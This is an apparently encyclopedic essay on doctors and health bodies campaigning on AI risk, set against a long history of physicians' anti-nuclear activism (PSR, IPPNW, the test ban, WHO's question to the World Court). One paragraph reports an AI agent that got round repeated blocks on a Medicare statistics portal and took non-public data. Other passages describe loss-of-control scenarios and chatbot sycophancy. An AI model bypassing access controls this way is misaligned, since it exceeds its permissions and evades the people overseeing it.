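# Health professions as organized advocates in AI risk governance

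## What it means for health professions to campaign on AI risk

Doctors, nurses, psychologists and their organizations have campaigned for more than sixty years on dangers that begin outside the clinic. American physicians organized against nuclear weapons in 1961, and health professionals later took on tobacco and climate change. In the 2020s they began campaigning on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Their demands range from safety rules for hospital software to international action against systems they fear could kill people on a very large scale.

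Should a doctor's view of advanced AI matter to a legislator, and why? In a letter dated 19 November, the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper argued that the US Senate is acting too slowly on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wrote of young people who cannot get established at work, families worried about energy bills, farmers worried about water, and AI experts who see a growing risk of a catastrophic incident. He mentioned medicine once, as a field where AI could bring breakthroughs, and did not mention health professionals.

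There is a reasonable case for hearing health professionals on AI risk, because clinicians see what a technology does after the people who bought it have moved on. *Not Replaced, but Reinvented*, a paper on training medical students for AI, gives the example of electronic health records. The US government pushed hospitals and practices to adopt them to make care better and more efficient, but the systems were hard to use, wore physicians out and contributed to bad outcomes for some patients. Doctors also know how much treatment a health system can deliver after a disaster, and where it runs out. But they can't judge from either kind of knowledge whether an AI company can keep control of its next system. How much weight a legislator should give a doctor therefore depends on the claim and on whom the doctor represents.

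### Who speaks, and for whom

A professional body is an association that represents a health profession and speaks in its name, such as the American Medical Association (AMA). The American College of Physicians (2026), in *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence*, lists six that spoke jointly on 1 October: the College, the AMA, and the national bodies for family doctors, paediatricians, obstetricians and gynaecologists, and surgeons. "Augmented intelligence" is the AMA's preferred term for AI that assists clinicians and does not replace them, so using it in the title already takes a position on AI's role. Lawmakers cannot easily dismiss six national bodies that agree. But an association that speaks for a whole profession needs a position most of its members can accept, and it has to look after their livelihoods as well as their patients.

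A campaign group is a voluntary organization of health workers formed around one cause, and it speaks only for its members. A famous example is International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of national medical groups founded in 1980. A very new one is Physicians for AI Safety, which *Physicians for AI Safety* (Armitage, Khurana and Jentzen, 2026) introduced to fellow doctors in October. Such a group can take a stark position quickly because it has no wider membership to persuade first, but for the same reason it cannot claim that the profession agrees.

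Health unions represent their members as employees. A union can negotiate a contract with a hospital that limits the use of an AI tool, or in many countries call a strike over it, without waiting for a law. Its direct power extends only to the employers it bargains with. The categories overlap. The British Medical Association is both a professional body and a registered trade union, so readers of its statements have to work out in which role it is speaking.

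A medical journal's positions are those of its editors, even when a professional body owns the journal. Editors decide what enters the medical literature, and the larger journals can bring experts together. In December 2022 Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, announced a commission on this century's global threats to health, chaired by Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and the health-statistics specialist Christopher Murray. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, reported its findings from Berlin in October. The commission named two threats that carry some chance of human extinction before 2100: nuclear war and the malicious use of AI. A journal can bring such a finding to health ministers but cannot make them act on it.

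The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. It issues guidance that health ministries can adopt, and its assembly can adopt treaties, as it did in 2003 with the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. None of the other organizations has that power. However, WHO answers to its member governments, which limit how it can use that power, and a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it.

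### Four routes into policy

Health professionals can produce evidence of harm. The British general practitioner Richard Armitage set out a programme for this in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (2025), a year before he helped to start the campaign group. He called for a coalition to document AI's effects on health with the rigour IPPNW brought to atomic weapons. It would study what automation does to mental health, how AI-driven misinformation changes health behaviour, and how much AI adds to biological threats. Researchers can already study people affected by automation and misinformation, but they have no patients to study from an engineered pandemic that has not happened.

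The evidence route fails here because nobody can count cases of a harm that lies in the future. According to Anderson, the Lancet Commission instead took its extinction figures from outside medicine, using a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The tournament asked 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 subject experts for the odds of catastrophe by 2100. The superforecasters put AI-driven extinction at 0.4% and the AI specialists put it at 3%. These estimates are useful, but they are four years old and the field has changed a great deal since.

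Doctors can also lend credibility to an argument that other people have already made. Armitage counts high public trust and practice in explaining risk among the profession's assets. But doctors' support is less persuasive if the audience concludes that they are outside their field or are repeating somebody else's sales talk. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball makes the second charge against extinction warnings in general, calling the idea a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. The origin of a claim does not settle whether it is true, but it does affect what a medical signature adds. If the doctors have no evidence beyond what AI researchers have published, their signatures bring the claim to more people but give a legislator no new reason to believe it.

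Lobbying on law is the most routine of the four. *Closing the Solidarity Gap Requires Closing the Accountability Gap for Patient-Facing AI* urges health workers to use the channels they already have, such as professional societies, specialty organizations and the government affairs offices of their institutions. These already shape payment policy, licensing and quality standards, and the paper treats them as the natural places to press for AI rules. But that history also exposes the lobbying to suspicion of professional self-interest, meaning a profession's stake in its own income, status, autonomy and legal monopoly, all of which AI affects. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* calls for physicians to help shape generative AI, and warns in the same passage that productivity gains may not bring them better pay or secure jobs. Lobbying fails when lawmakers decide that a safety argument is really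 an argument for protecting jobs.

Finally, doctors can link colleagues across hostile states. Physicians in rival countries read the same journals and treat the same diseases, so they have something to discuss even when their governments barely speak. IPPNW brought American and Soviet doctors together on this basis, and Armitage hopes that medical networks could support international cooperation on AI in the same way. This approach fails if either government chooses its country's delegation or punishes members who criticize it.

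### The frame and the messenger

Health framing means presenting a policy question as a matter of illness, injury, death and prevention. Clinician credibility is the trust an audience gives a message because a health professional delivers it. The two are easy to confuse because doctors usually supply both, but either can occur without the other.

Two nearly identical statements show the difference between framing AI as a health risk and having health professionals campaign on it. In 2023 many technology leaders signed an open letter, quoted by Armitage, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. This is a health framing, since it compares AI to disease and aims to prevent mass death, but it did not take doctors to make it. The statement that Physicians for AI Safety asks doctors to sign makes the same comparison, but refers to "severe harm"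 instead of extinction. If legislators respond differently to the doctors' version, the cause must be the signatories, the milder wording, or the three years that have passed since the letter.

Clinicians can also speak about AI with little or no reference to health. A physician who testified only about licensing, for example, would still have a physician's standing. In *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor*, the American Medical Association (AMA) distinguished AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reported an AMA framework in August in which the association insists that doctors stay central to patient care. Both positions have a patient-safety argument behind them, but they are also part of a dispute over scope of practice, the tasks that the law reserves for a licensed profession.

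The frame covers many kinds of threat. The Lancet Commission measured threats in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. It listed 17 threats that it forecasts will each cause at least a billion DALYs by 2100; COVID-19 caused about 500 million. Kanem called the definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive", and the list includes obesity and poor education as well as nuclear war. In *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the World Health Summit listed malicious AI use alongside pandemics, conventional war and drug-resistant infection as threats to the health of billions.

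Measuring risks in a common unit helps a minister with one budget, but it can also make unlike risks look equally well measured. Epidemiologists have decades of data behind the commission's estimate that policy could still save 23 billion DALYs on obesity, and they have nothing comparable for AI. Armitage extends the public health frame in another way, arguing that automation is a public health problem because it may cause mass unemployment, which damages health. Each step is sensible, but the same reasoning would make interest rates a public health problem, and few people would conclude that doctors should set them.

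### Three groups of risk

"AI risk" covers at least three different things in these campaigns, and a doctor's authority is not the same for each.

Errors in patient care are the AI risk closest to a clinician's own work. They include missed diagnoses, unsafe advice, invented facts in a summary, and bias. Armitage describes a commercial algorithm that affected over 200 million people in the US health system and used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of need. Because the system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, the algorithm underestimated how many Black patients needed extra help. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* draws on 58 sources about agents, newer AI systems that carry out a task over many steps and use other software. It finds that features such as lasting memory and coordination between several agents can spread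 an error and make it harder to tell who is responsible. The review separates risks supported by direct evidence on agents from those it infers from other medical AI, and advocates should do the same.

Harms to ordinary users happen where no clinician is present. People turn to chatbots for company, emotional support and advice, and Armitage, Khurana and Jentzen list dependency, isolation, self-harm and damage to children's development among the possible results. One mechanism is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user. In an earlier paper, Armitage imagines a person in a mental health crisis who tells a chatbot they plan to stop antipsychotic medication abruptly, and the chatbot calls it an excellent idea. Psychologists and psychiatrists know a lot about people in that situation but less about how the chatbot works, and its maker holds most of the records of what users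 say to it.

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Its two sources, misuse and loss of control, call for different remedies. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with AI, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking the computers that run a country's hospitals. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and that they cannot stop. Armitage gives the example of a very capable system that is told to improve maternal health and chooses forced sterilization, since women who never become pregnant cannot die in childbirth.

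A small incident in June 2026 illustrates some of the behaviour that worries people. An OpenAI agent researching public medical spending was repeatedly blocked on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, found ways round the blocks and took non-public information. Armitage, Khurana and Jentzen report that OpenAI did not notice until August. The agent apparently reached no personal information, and nobody was hurt. The incident is evidence that developers cannot yet reliably keep an agent within bounds, but it is far from being evidence about extinction.

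Advocates do not always distinguish misuse from loss of control. The threat the Lancet Commission lists is malicious use, but the forecasts Anderson quotes from it are for AI-driven extinction, which could happen without malice. Doctors have relevant expertise on misuse, at least where the weapon is a pathogen, because they know how fast wards fill and how long a vaccine takes. On loss of control, they depend almost entirely on other people's expertise.

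### Who governs AI in late 2026

No single authority regulates AI. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews AI software that counts as a medical device, and state boards license the professionals who use it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both medical systems and the most capable general models, often called frontier AI. American rules for frontier AI come mainly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares these laws.

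Congress may yet replace state AI laws with national rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft in June that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July, two Republican representatives, with a Democrat among the cosponsors, proposed the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, under uniform national standards with duties that vary by developer size.

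The Senate has moved more slowly. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election. After the election, *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set limits quickly in the next Congress. In a letter, Senator Hickenlooper asked the next majority leader for a plan on day one that includes support for outside testing of AI models and a possible ban on systems that improve themselves without human direction. He also wants the Senate to consider a select committee on AI. A medical organization that wants to testify on catastrophic risk might therefore find that the Senate does not yet have the right committee.

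## Doctors against nuclear war, 1961 to 1991

The doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons began in Boston in 1961 and peaked in 1985, when a joint organization of American and Soviet physicians won the Nobel Peace Prize. How much the campaign achieved matters here because Armitage takes it as a model for what doctors could do about AI.

The doctors' movement against nuclear war started without the help of the profession's main bodies. Alexander (2013), in *The origins of Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR)*, recalls that the American Medical Association was busy fighting "socialized" medicine, and that most doctors thought nuclear weapons were a political matter for experts. In March 1961 Alexander, then a young heart specialist, went with his supervisor Bernard Lown to hear the British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker speak at a private house in Cambridge, Massachusetts.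 Lown remembered a warning that the arms race would end in extinction, while Alexander remembers hearing about radioactive fallout in children's teeth. Lown began inviting colleagues to his home every two weeks, and about a dozen of them became Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR).

### The modelled attack on Boston

The group found almost nothing in print about what hydrogen bombs would do to a city and its hospitals, so they decided to write an account themselves. They took their data mainly from 1959 congressional committee hearings. They modeled an attack in which ten weapons hit Massachusetts with a combined force equal to 56 million tons of TNT, or more than 4,000 Hiroshima bombs.

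Lown summarizes the results in *The Final Epidemic*, the opening chapter of his 2008 memoir. Greater Boston then had 2,875,000 people. One million would die at once, another million would have fatal injuries, and a further 500,000 would be injured but would probably live. Only a tenth of the city's 6,500 doctors would be alive, unhurt and able to work. Each would face about 1,700 badly injured people. A doctor who gave each patient ten minutes and worked twenty hours a day would need up to two weeks to see everyone once, and most of the fatally injured would die before their turn. (Sharing all 1.5 million injured among 650 doctors gives about 2,300 patients each, so Lown's figures don't quite fit together, but the higher number only makes the situation worse.)

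Lown's twelve-year-old daughter counted the hospital beds inside the zones of blast, fire and radiation. In the model, surviving doctors had no usable beds, X-rays, drugs, blood or oxygen. British doctors later made a similar comparison for London, estimating that a one-megaton bomb in daytime would leave 650,000 people with major burns, when all hospitals in England and Wales had 136,000 acute beds.

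The Boston group expected epidemics to kill more than a third of the survivors within a year, because people would be hungry and crowded, without clean water or antibiotics. The radiologist Herbert Abrams, who became a founder of IPPNW, later did the same exercise for the whole United States. The Harvard Crimson's *War Aftermath Described* (1981) reported his conclusion that infection would be the biggest medical problem for survivors of the first attack.

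The doctors concluded from all this that medicine could offer no useful response to nuclear war and that prevention was the only option. Doctors already reason this way about rabies. It is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, so they vaccinate people before then.

The inference is hard to fault for an attack as large as the one in the model, but it depends heavily on the assumption that no outside help would come. Hiroshima did get outside help, and after a single explosion other American cities could have sent doctors and supplies to Boston. The argument also did not settle how to prevent a war. Someone who believed in deterrence, the doctrine that the threat of retaliation stops an enemy from attacking, could accept every number in the papers and conclude that the United States needed more weapons.

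Many Americans were building fallout shelters at home, and the government did nothing to discourage them. In the papers, the doctors argued that firestorms would use up the oxygen and suffocate people in their shelters. Lown considered the end of the shelter craze perhaps the papers' most important result, though he gives no figures to show that they caused it.

Joseph Garland, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, at first rejected the papers. He told Lown that the subject was political and that the journal's owner, the conservative Massachusetts Medical Society, would fire him. Then he read them over a weekend and changed his mind. Alexander recalls that Garland still had to overcome strong opposition on his editorial board. The papers came out on 31 May 1962 and made the front pages in Boston. Lown expected the Pentagon to attack them, but he received nearly 600 requests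 for copies from people in the armed forces. PSR grew from a few Bostonians to several hundred members across the country.

### Baby teeth and the test ban

While PSR modelled a hypothetical nuclear war, a group in St Louis was measuring an effect that nuclear tests were already having on children. Above-ground tests scatter strontium-90, a radioactive isotope that the body handles much like calcium. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* describes how it reached children. Wind carried fallout east from the Nevada test site, rain brought it down on pastures, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk.

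In the 1950s, the government's Atomic Energy Commission also studied how many weapons could be exploded before fallout endangered people (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021, *I gave my baby tooth to science*). The St Louis Committee for Nuclear Information, run by scientists and citizens, started its own survey in the same decade, before PSR existed.

A baby tooth takes up strontium while it forms, around the time of birth, and falls out some years later, so researchers could measure early exposure without taking tissue from healthy children. Parents donated about 320,000 teeth, according to Munz (2021), in *Harvard University research revives use of decades-old famous St. Louis Baby Tooth*. The Washington University dental school measured the strontium-90 in them, and the researchers compared children by place and year of birth. St Louis levels were higher than in most of the other American and Canadian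 areas studied, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. Children born there in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950.

Popular accounts often connect that last figure to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963. The physician Eric Reiss, whose wife Louise led the survey, testified to the Senate about it that year. Her obituary in The Week, *Louise Reiss, 1920–2011*, says he presented the 50-fold increase. He can't have, because a child born in 1963 would not lose a first tooth until about 1969. The senators must have heard earlier results, from children born in the 1950s.

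The survey also measured exposure rather than illness, so the teeth alone could not disprove the claim by Shields Warren, a pathologist who advised presidents, that there was no evidence of medical risk from low-level radiation. Harvard researchers are only now using the survey to study how such exposures affected people's health later in life.

Still, the results probably had some influence. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* credits them with a direct role and states that President Kennedy cited the findings when he signed the treaty. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* is also sympathetic to the survey but more careful, noting that Kennedy was already seeking a test ban and that the researchers sent their results to his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. In a speech in July 1963, Kennedy spoke of children "with cancer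 in their bones" and leukaemia in their blood. The survey had helped to spread that fear, although the passage does not mention teeth.

Others had at least as strong a claim to credit for the treaty. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had stopped testing in 1958, and the United States followed five months later. By Lown's account, Wiesner gave major credit to two citizens' groups, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy and Women Strike for Peace. The survey most plausibly added to public pressure and helped the treaty through the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds majority. Lown recalls that the White House also asked PSR to help at that stage by sponsoring newspaper advertisements in Midwestern states whose senators opposed the treaty.

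The treaty stopped the three countries from testing in the air, in space and under water, and strontium-90 levels in baby teeth soon fell. But it allowed underground tests, which they continued. Alexander blames mutual distrust and disputes over inspections for the failure to agree on a complete ban.

### How Lown and Chazov built IPPNW

PSR lost momentum in the late 1960s as its members turned to Vietnam and other causes. The paediatrician Helen Caldicott and others revived it in 1978. Her main concern was nuclear power, and the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant the next year brought PSR thousands of members. The American College of Physicians' *Medical consequences of radiation accidents* (1982) reports that worried patients flooded their doctors with telephone calls after the accident, and that the doctors did not know enough to advise them. The calls show that the public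 trusted doctors on radiation.

By then, Lown thought his side had failed. He told Metta Spencer in the 1994 interview *Lown, Bernard* that whatever argument he made for disarmament, Americans always answered that the Russians couldn't be trusted. He decided to work with some Russians in response.

Lown knew Soviet doctors through his work as a cardiologist. In his memoir, he recounts that the Soviet government asked him in 1972 to advise on an unnamed patient. He went on to work with Soviet cardiologists on sudden cardiac death, and became friends with Yevgeniy Chazov, the leading Soviet cardiologist and the personal doctor of the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. James Muller, a younger colleague who spoke Russian, urged Lown to write to Chazov about a joint medical organization. When Lown and Chazov met in Moscow in March 1980, Chazov argued that the plan was hopeless and would wreck their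 careers, but after several hours he agreed to join.

The partnership nearly collapsed before it had a name, as Lown recounts in *Prescription for Survival*. He had promised American colleagues that a letter of support from the Soviet side would arrive before a meeting in June 1980. The letter came, signed by 62 senior Soviet medical scientists. Its first and last pages were friendly, but on the second page the signatories blamed the arms race on American imperialism. Lown and Abrams thought the letter would end the project if anyone read it, so they withheld the text from the 32 academics who attended and told them only that it contained some unfortunate language. This was probably wise as tactics, but it meant hiding an important fact from their own recruits while asking the public to trust them because they stuck to the facts.

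Three Americans and three Soviets met in Geneva that December. Muller opened the meeting in Russian and presented a pile of American press cuttings on Soviet labour camps, Stalin's crimes and human rights abuses. He wanted to show the Soviet doctors what Americans thought of their country. The surgeon Mikhail Kuzin shouted at him and walked out, and Lown spent about two hours calming everyone down. The six then agreed to found IPPNW and to keep to the medical case against nuclear war.

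This single-issue rule made the organization possible. Soviet members could not criticize their government and remain members, and Americans would not have joined a group that repeated Soviet propaganda. The rule also meant that IPPNW would say nothing about the invasion of Afghanistan or the treatment of dissidents. But the doctors applied it loosely. IPPNW soon called for a freeze on making and deploying nuclear weapons, and for governments to move military money into health. Doctors could be certain that nuclear war would be a medical disaster without being sure that a freeze would prevent it.

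IPPNW held its first congress in Virginia in March 1981 and another every year for much of the decade. About 450 people, including politicians, attended the 1984 meeting in Helsinki. The congresses attracted reporters and gave Soviet and American experts a respectable reason to meet. Lown says he introduced the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov to the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel at the 1983 congress in Amsterdam and told them to work together.

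In June 1982, IPPNW put American doctors on Soviet television. According to Time, they had suggested the idea to the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who answered, "Why not?" Three American and three Soviet doctors talked for an hour about what nuclear war would do to people, having agreed beforehand not to discuss national policy. They told viewers that shelters would not save them, contradicting the Soviet officials who had implied that their country could come out ahead in a nuclear war.

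Nobody seems to know how many people watched the programme. Time estimated 50 million, Lown remembered 100 to 150 million, and a New Zealand television preview, *Soviet, U.S. doctors discuss nuclear war*, gave 200 million. Sergei Batovrin, an exiled Soviet peace activist, claimed that the authorities had buried the programme by showing it once, unannounced, during working hours. It was in fact repeated, as Time reported that same summer. IPPNW complained in *Studies, reports, other print resources* that American networks refused to show the programme, but an American production later used about 40 minutes of it.

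By 1985 IPPNW represented about 135,000 doctors in 60 countries. Lown and Chazov accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on its behalf in Oslo that December.

### The Soviet test moratorium

The largest claim anyone makes for IPPNW is that it helped stop Soviet nuclear testing. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, announced that July that the Soviet Union would stop testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, finally to 1 January 1987, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986) reported. The Reagan administration refused to join, saying a halt was against American and allied security interests, and Soviet testing resumed in February 1987.

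Lown told Spencer that the idea was his own. At Amsterdam in 1983 he proposed that one side should take a step towards disarmament without waiting for negotiations, then press the other side to match it. A halt to testing would come first because everyone could see it. He raised this with scientists and officials on his many trips to Moscow. Most of the scientists liked it, but Alexander Bessmertnykh at the foreign ministry predicted that the Americans would ignore a halt, the press would lose interest, and the Soviets would look like liars when they started testing again. Lown later admitted that Bessmertnykh had been right about the press.

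Chazov also opposed calling for an end to nuclear testing, because everyone would assume that the Soviet leadership had approved whatever he said. In January 1985 he and Lown were due to give a press conference in Los Angeles. The Communist Party official travelling with Chazov rejected the draft statement, and a member of Lown's staff kept rewriting it. Minutes before two o'clock, as reporters were coming in, Chazov said "to hell with it" and signed a call to end testing. Lown believed that officials in Moscow then mistook the statement for Soviet policy. He says that in May, officials at a banquet in Moscow told him he had succeeded and gave him the date on which Gorbachev would announce the halt to testing.

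If Lown remembered the banquet correctly, he knew about the decision more than two months early, which would be good evidence that he was close to the people making it. But he was describing his own achievement nine years later, to an interviewer who already believed that peace groups had changed Soviet policy. He acknowledged that he had no way of knowing how Moscow had received the Los Angeles statement. His best-looking evidence is a 1993 note from Gorbachev, thanking him for help without which "this treaty" would probably not have happened. The treaty was the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles, not the test halt. When Spencer asked later in the interview how Gorbachev came to agree to that treaty, Lown said he didn't know of any foreign influence on the decision.

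Gorbachev's meeting with IPPNW's leadership came too late to explain the halt in testing. *Pravda* reported it on 19 December 1985, more than four months after testing stopped, and the co-chairmen appeared at a televised news conference in Moscow the same day, according to a listing in JPRS (1986), a US government translation series. The meeting could have encouraged Gorbachev to extend the halt in January 1986. Any influence on the original decision must have come through other people.

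Velikhov may have been one of them. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, in Physics Today, describes how he travelled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984 and then became a close adviser. As a physicist who knew the weapons and had his own American contacts, Velikhov didn't need doctors to tell him about a test ban. Von Hippel's recollections in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2019) suggest a simpler source, Khrushchev's 1958 halt to testing. But if Lown did introduce Velikhov to von Hippel, the physicists' channel came about partly through an IPPNW congress.

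The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has made the most thorough case for outside influence, using Russian archives and interviews with people on both sides. *Unarmed Forces* (Evangelista, 1999) concludes that international networks of scientists and doctors were at times crucial to Soviet policy, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society and strengthened the moderates there. A review of the book in Physics Today concludes that the halt in testing did not come from the Soviet defence and foreign ministries, and was at least partly the work of individuals and international groups. Bessmertnykh's hostility fits that account, but the account credits a mixture of people, with IPPNW only one part of it.

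In *Toward Nuclear Abolition*, the historian Lawrence Wittner looks beyond the experts and gives much of the credit for the turn against nuclear weapons to the mass movement, including the large protests in Western Europe and the American campaign for a nuclear freeze. Gorbachev certainly had a Western public to appeal to, but Lown's own account indicates that its power was limited. Lown's plan needed a peace movement strong enough to make Washington stop testing too. When the officials in Moscow congratulated him, he panicked because he knew no such movement existed.

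Gorbachev also had reasons of his own. Von Hippel (2013) writes that Gorbachev and his liberal advisers wanted to end the arms race. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, notes that Gorbachev had little to do with nuclear questions until late in his career, which makes it more plausible that he picked up ideas from outside. The weak Soviet economy also gave him a reason to spend less on arms. One of Lown's trainees had found syringes in short supply at one of Moscow's best hospitals, and Lown thought the country desperately needed to spend its money on things other than missiles. Economic weakness explains why Gorbachev would want a cheaper arms race, but not why he would begin with a unilateral halt to nuclear testing.

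American officials dismissed the Soviet halt in nuclear testing as propaganda, Time reported, and began to listen only when Gorbachev offered in December 1985 to let inspectors into the country. American scientists soon went to a Soviet test site to help monitor the halt, work that required training in physics rather than medicine.

I don't think the evidence shows that the doctors were necessary. Without IPPNW, Gorbachev would still have had Velikhov, Khrushchev's example and a struggling economy.

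IPPNW probably helped keep the idea of a one-sided halt under discussion in Moscow and made it more respectable. Neither the testimony nor Evangelista's conclusions establish a larger role.

### Sakharov, Soviet control and the doctors' expertise

The 1985 Nobel Peace Prize brought IPPNW its worst publicity. In September 1973 Chazov had signed a public letter against Andrei Sakharov, who helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later became the country's most famous dissident, and won the Peace Prize in 1975. When reporters asked Chazov about the letter, he said he had not expected to start with that subject. Then a Soviet journalist in the room had a heart attack, and the two prize-winning cardiologists went to help him. Outside the award ceremony, 200 to 300 people protested for human rights.

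Lown defended his friend Chazov for years. He told Spencer that Sakharov had supported American missiles, which any Russian would have seen as treason, and that Chazov had offered to treat Sakharov whenever he needed it. But the text of the letter, printed in a hostile essay in the conservative magazine Chronicles, contains nothing about American missiles. Writing as "representatives of the most humane profession", the signatories condemned Sakharov for "slander" against the Soviet people and for his statements to foreign reporters. Chazov had used his standing as a doctor to support the persecution of a dissident, and IPPNW was now asking the world to trust him because of that standing.

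In IPPNW's better reply, Lown argued that survival is the most basic human right, since people need to be alive to have any others. Another American member, Loring Conant, quoted Sakharov himself as saying that disarmament must come first. The *Chronicles* essay added the part Conant had left out, in which Sakharov went on to say that disarmament cannot be separated from the openness of a society and trust between nations. Sakharov had a practical point, because a government that jails its critics is harder to inspect, and disputes over inspection had already blocked a complete test ban in 1963.

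The same essay attacked the partnership as unequal. It argued that the Americans could say what they liked while Chazov spoke for the Soviet government, so every compromise would favour the Soviet side. Soviet police were arresting independent antinuclear protesters in Moscow at about the time of the Oslo ceremony. Lown's own stories support much of this, from the letter of 1980 to the party official in Los Angeles. They also show why he wanted Chazov as a partner. An independent Soviet doctor could have spoken freely but would have had no access to the leadership and might have gone to prison.

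In The World's *Longtime anti-nuclear activist* (2013), Lown was asked whether he had ever felt used by the Kremlin. He answered that "we wanted to be used by the Kremlin, and also the White House." That is a good answer as long as the influence runs both ways, and the television programme suggests that it sometimes did, since Soviet viewers heard that civil defence was useless. Lown also claimed that 12 of the 30 leaders of an East German opposition group were IPPNW activists, because IPPNW was one of the few organizations they could legally join. He wasn't sure of the group's name, so the numbers may not be exact.

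However, Chazov used his Nobel speech to attack President Reagan's planned missile shield. The *Chronicles* essay also complained that IPPNW often compared the price of vaccines with the price of American missiles but never mentioned Soviet ones. Such one-sided examples would weaken a rule against partisan politics.

The last charge was that doctors had left their field. The essay argued that being good at medicine does not make anyone good at foreign policy, and that physicists knew far more about nuclear weapons. PSR's founders had worried about this in 1961. They answered in their statement of purpose that a doctor is both a scientist, who should tell the public what the weapons do, and a clinician, who is used to making life-and-death decisions on incomplete data. The first half is convincing. Doctors knew about burns, infection and hospital capacity, and in 1987 the World Health Organization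 reached the same conclusion about prevention. The second half is weaker, because clinicians who decide under uncertainty have usually seen many similar patients, while nobody has comparable experience with nuclear crises.

Some doctors later dealt with the problem by writing with someone who had worked with nuclear weapons. Lachlan Forrow, a physician, and Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, used the medical case to argue for taking nuclear missiles off high alert to prevent an accidental launch (Forrow and Blair 1998).

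## From the World Court to the nuclear ban treaty

IPPNW's founders created it to connect doctors in two hostile superpowers. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, members had to decide whether to keep focusing on nuclear weapons or to oppose war in general.

A wider mission would let members speak from experience with their own patients, since doctors treat gunshot and landmine injuries but hardly any have treated a victim of a nuclear explosion. But the old rule of speaking only about nuclear war had held together people who disagreed about nearly everything else, and every new cause would give them something more to disagree about.

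IPPNW widened its mission but kept its focus on nuclear weapons. According to its list of milestones, it sent investigators, called for peace and delivered tons of medical and food supplies during the 1991 Gulf War. It later joined the campaign to ban landmines, and in 2001 it took up the issue of small arms, an effort led by its African, Latin American and South Asian affiliates. In October 2025 it set up a working group on the use of AI in nuclear command and control.

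Even so, a nuclear campaign did the most to keep the members together in the 1990s. *The World Court Project* (Dewes and Green, 2002) quotes IPPNW's director, Michael Christ, who called that campaign a "shining light" in difficult times because everyone knew the objective and there was a time frame.

### WHO's question to the World Court

The campaign built on earlier WHO work. In 1981 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, asked for an expert study of what nuclear war would do to health and health services. The experts reported in 1983, and a second group updated their work in 1987. Like the Boston doctors in 1962, the second group concluded that prevention was the only remedy. They added that it was not for them to outline the political steps, and this reservation later counted against WHO.

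IPPNW's *Re-engaging WHO in nuclear weapons and health* (2024) credits these reports with helping to end the Cold War. That is hard to believe, since IPPNW had much more direct contacts with Moscow and even their effect is uncertain.

Harold Evans, a retired New Zealand magistrate, came up with the idea of going to court. Treaties outlawed chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones, and from 1986 Evans pressed governments to seek an opinion from the International Court of Justice, often called the World Court, on whether existing law already prohibited nuclear weapons. The Court gives non-binding advisory opinions, but only at the request of certain United Nations bodies. The General Assembly was the obvious choice, but campaigners thought they would need at least 50 states to sponsor the request there to withstand pressure from the nuclear powers.

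In late 1991 Erich Geiringer, a Wellington doctor in IPPNW's New Zealand branch, began urging his colleagues to go through WHO instead. UN specialized agencies such as WHO may also put legal questions to the Court if the questions arise within the scope of their activities. IPPNW had held official status at WHO since 1985, and its members knew many of the delegates.

A first attempt, in May 1992, failed because the resolution was not on the agenda and few governments were ready to back it. Over the next year, IPPNW's members lobbied health ministers wherever they had a branch and visited more than 20 diplomatic missions in Geneva. They returned with 22 sponsoring countries. Some of the health ministers who led this group were IPPNW members. Western governments objected that WHO had no competence to consult the World Court, and lobbied hard against the resolution. The sponsors then obtained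 a secret ballot, and on 14 May 1993 the resolution passed 73 to 40, with 10 abstentions.

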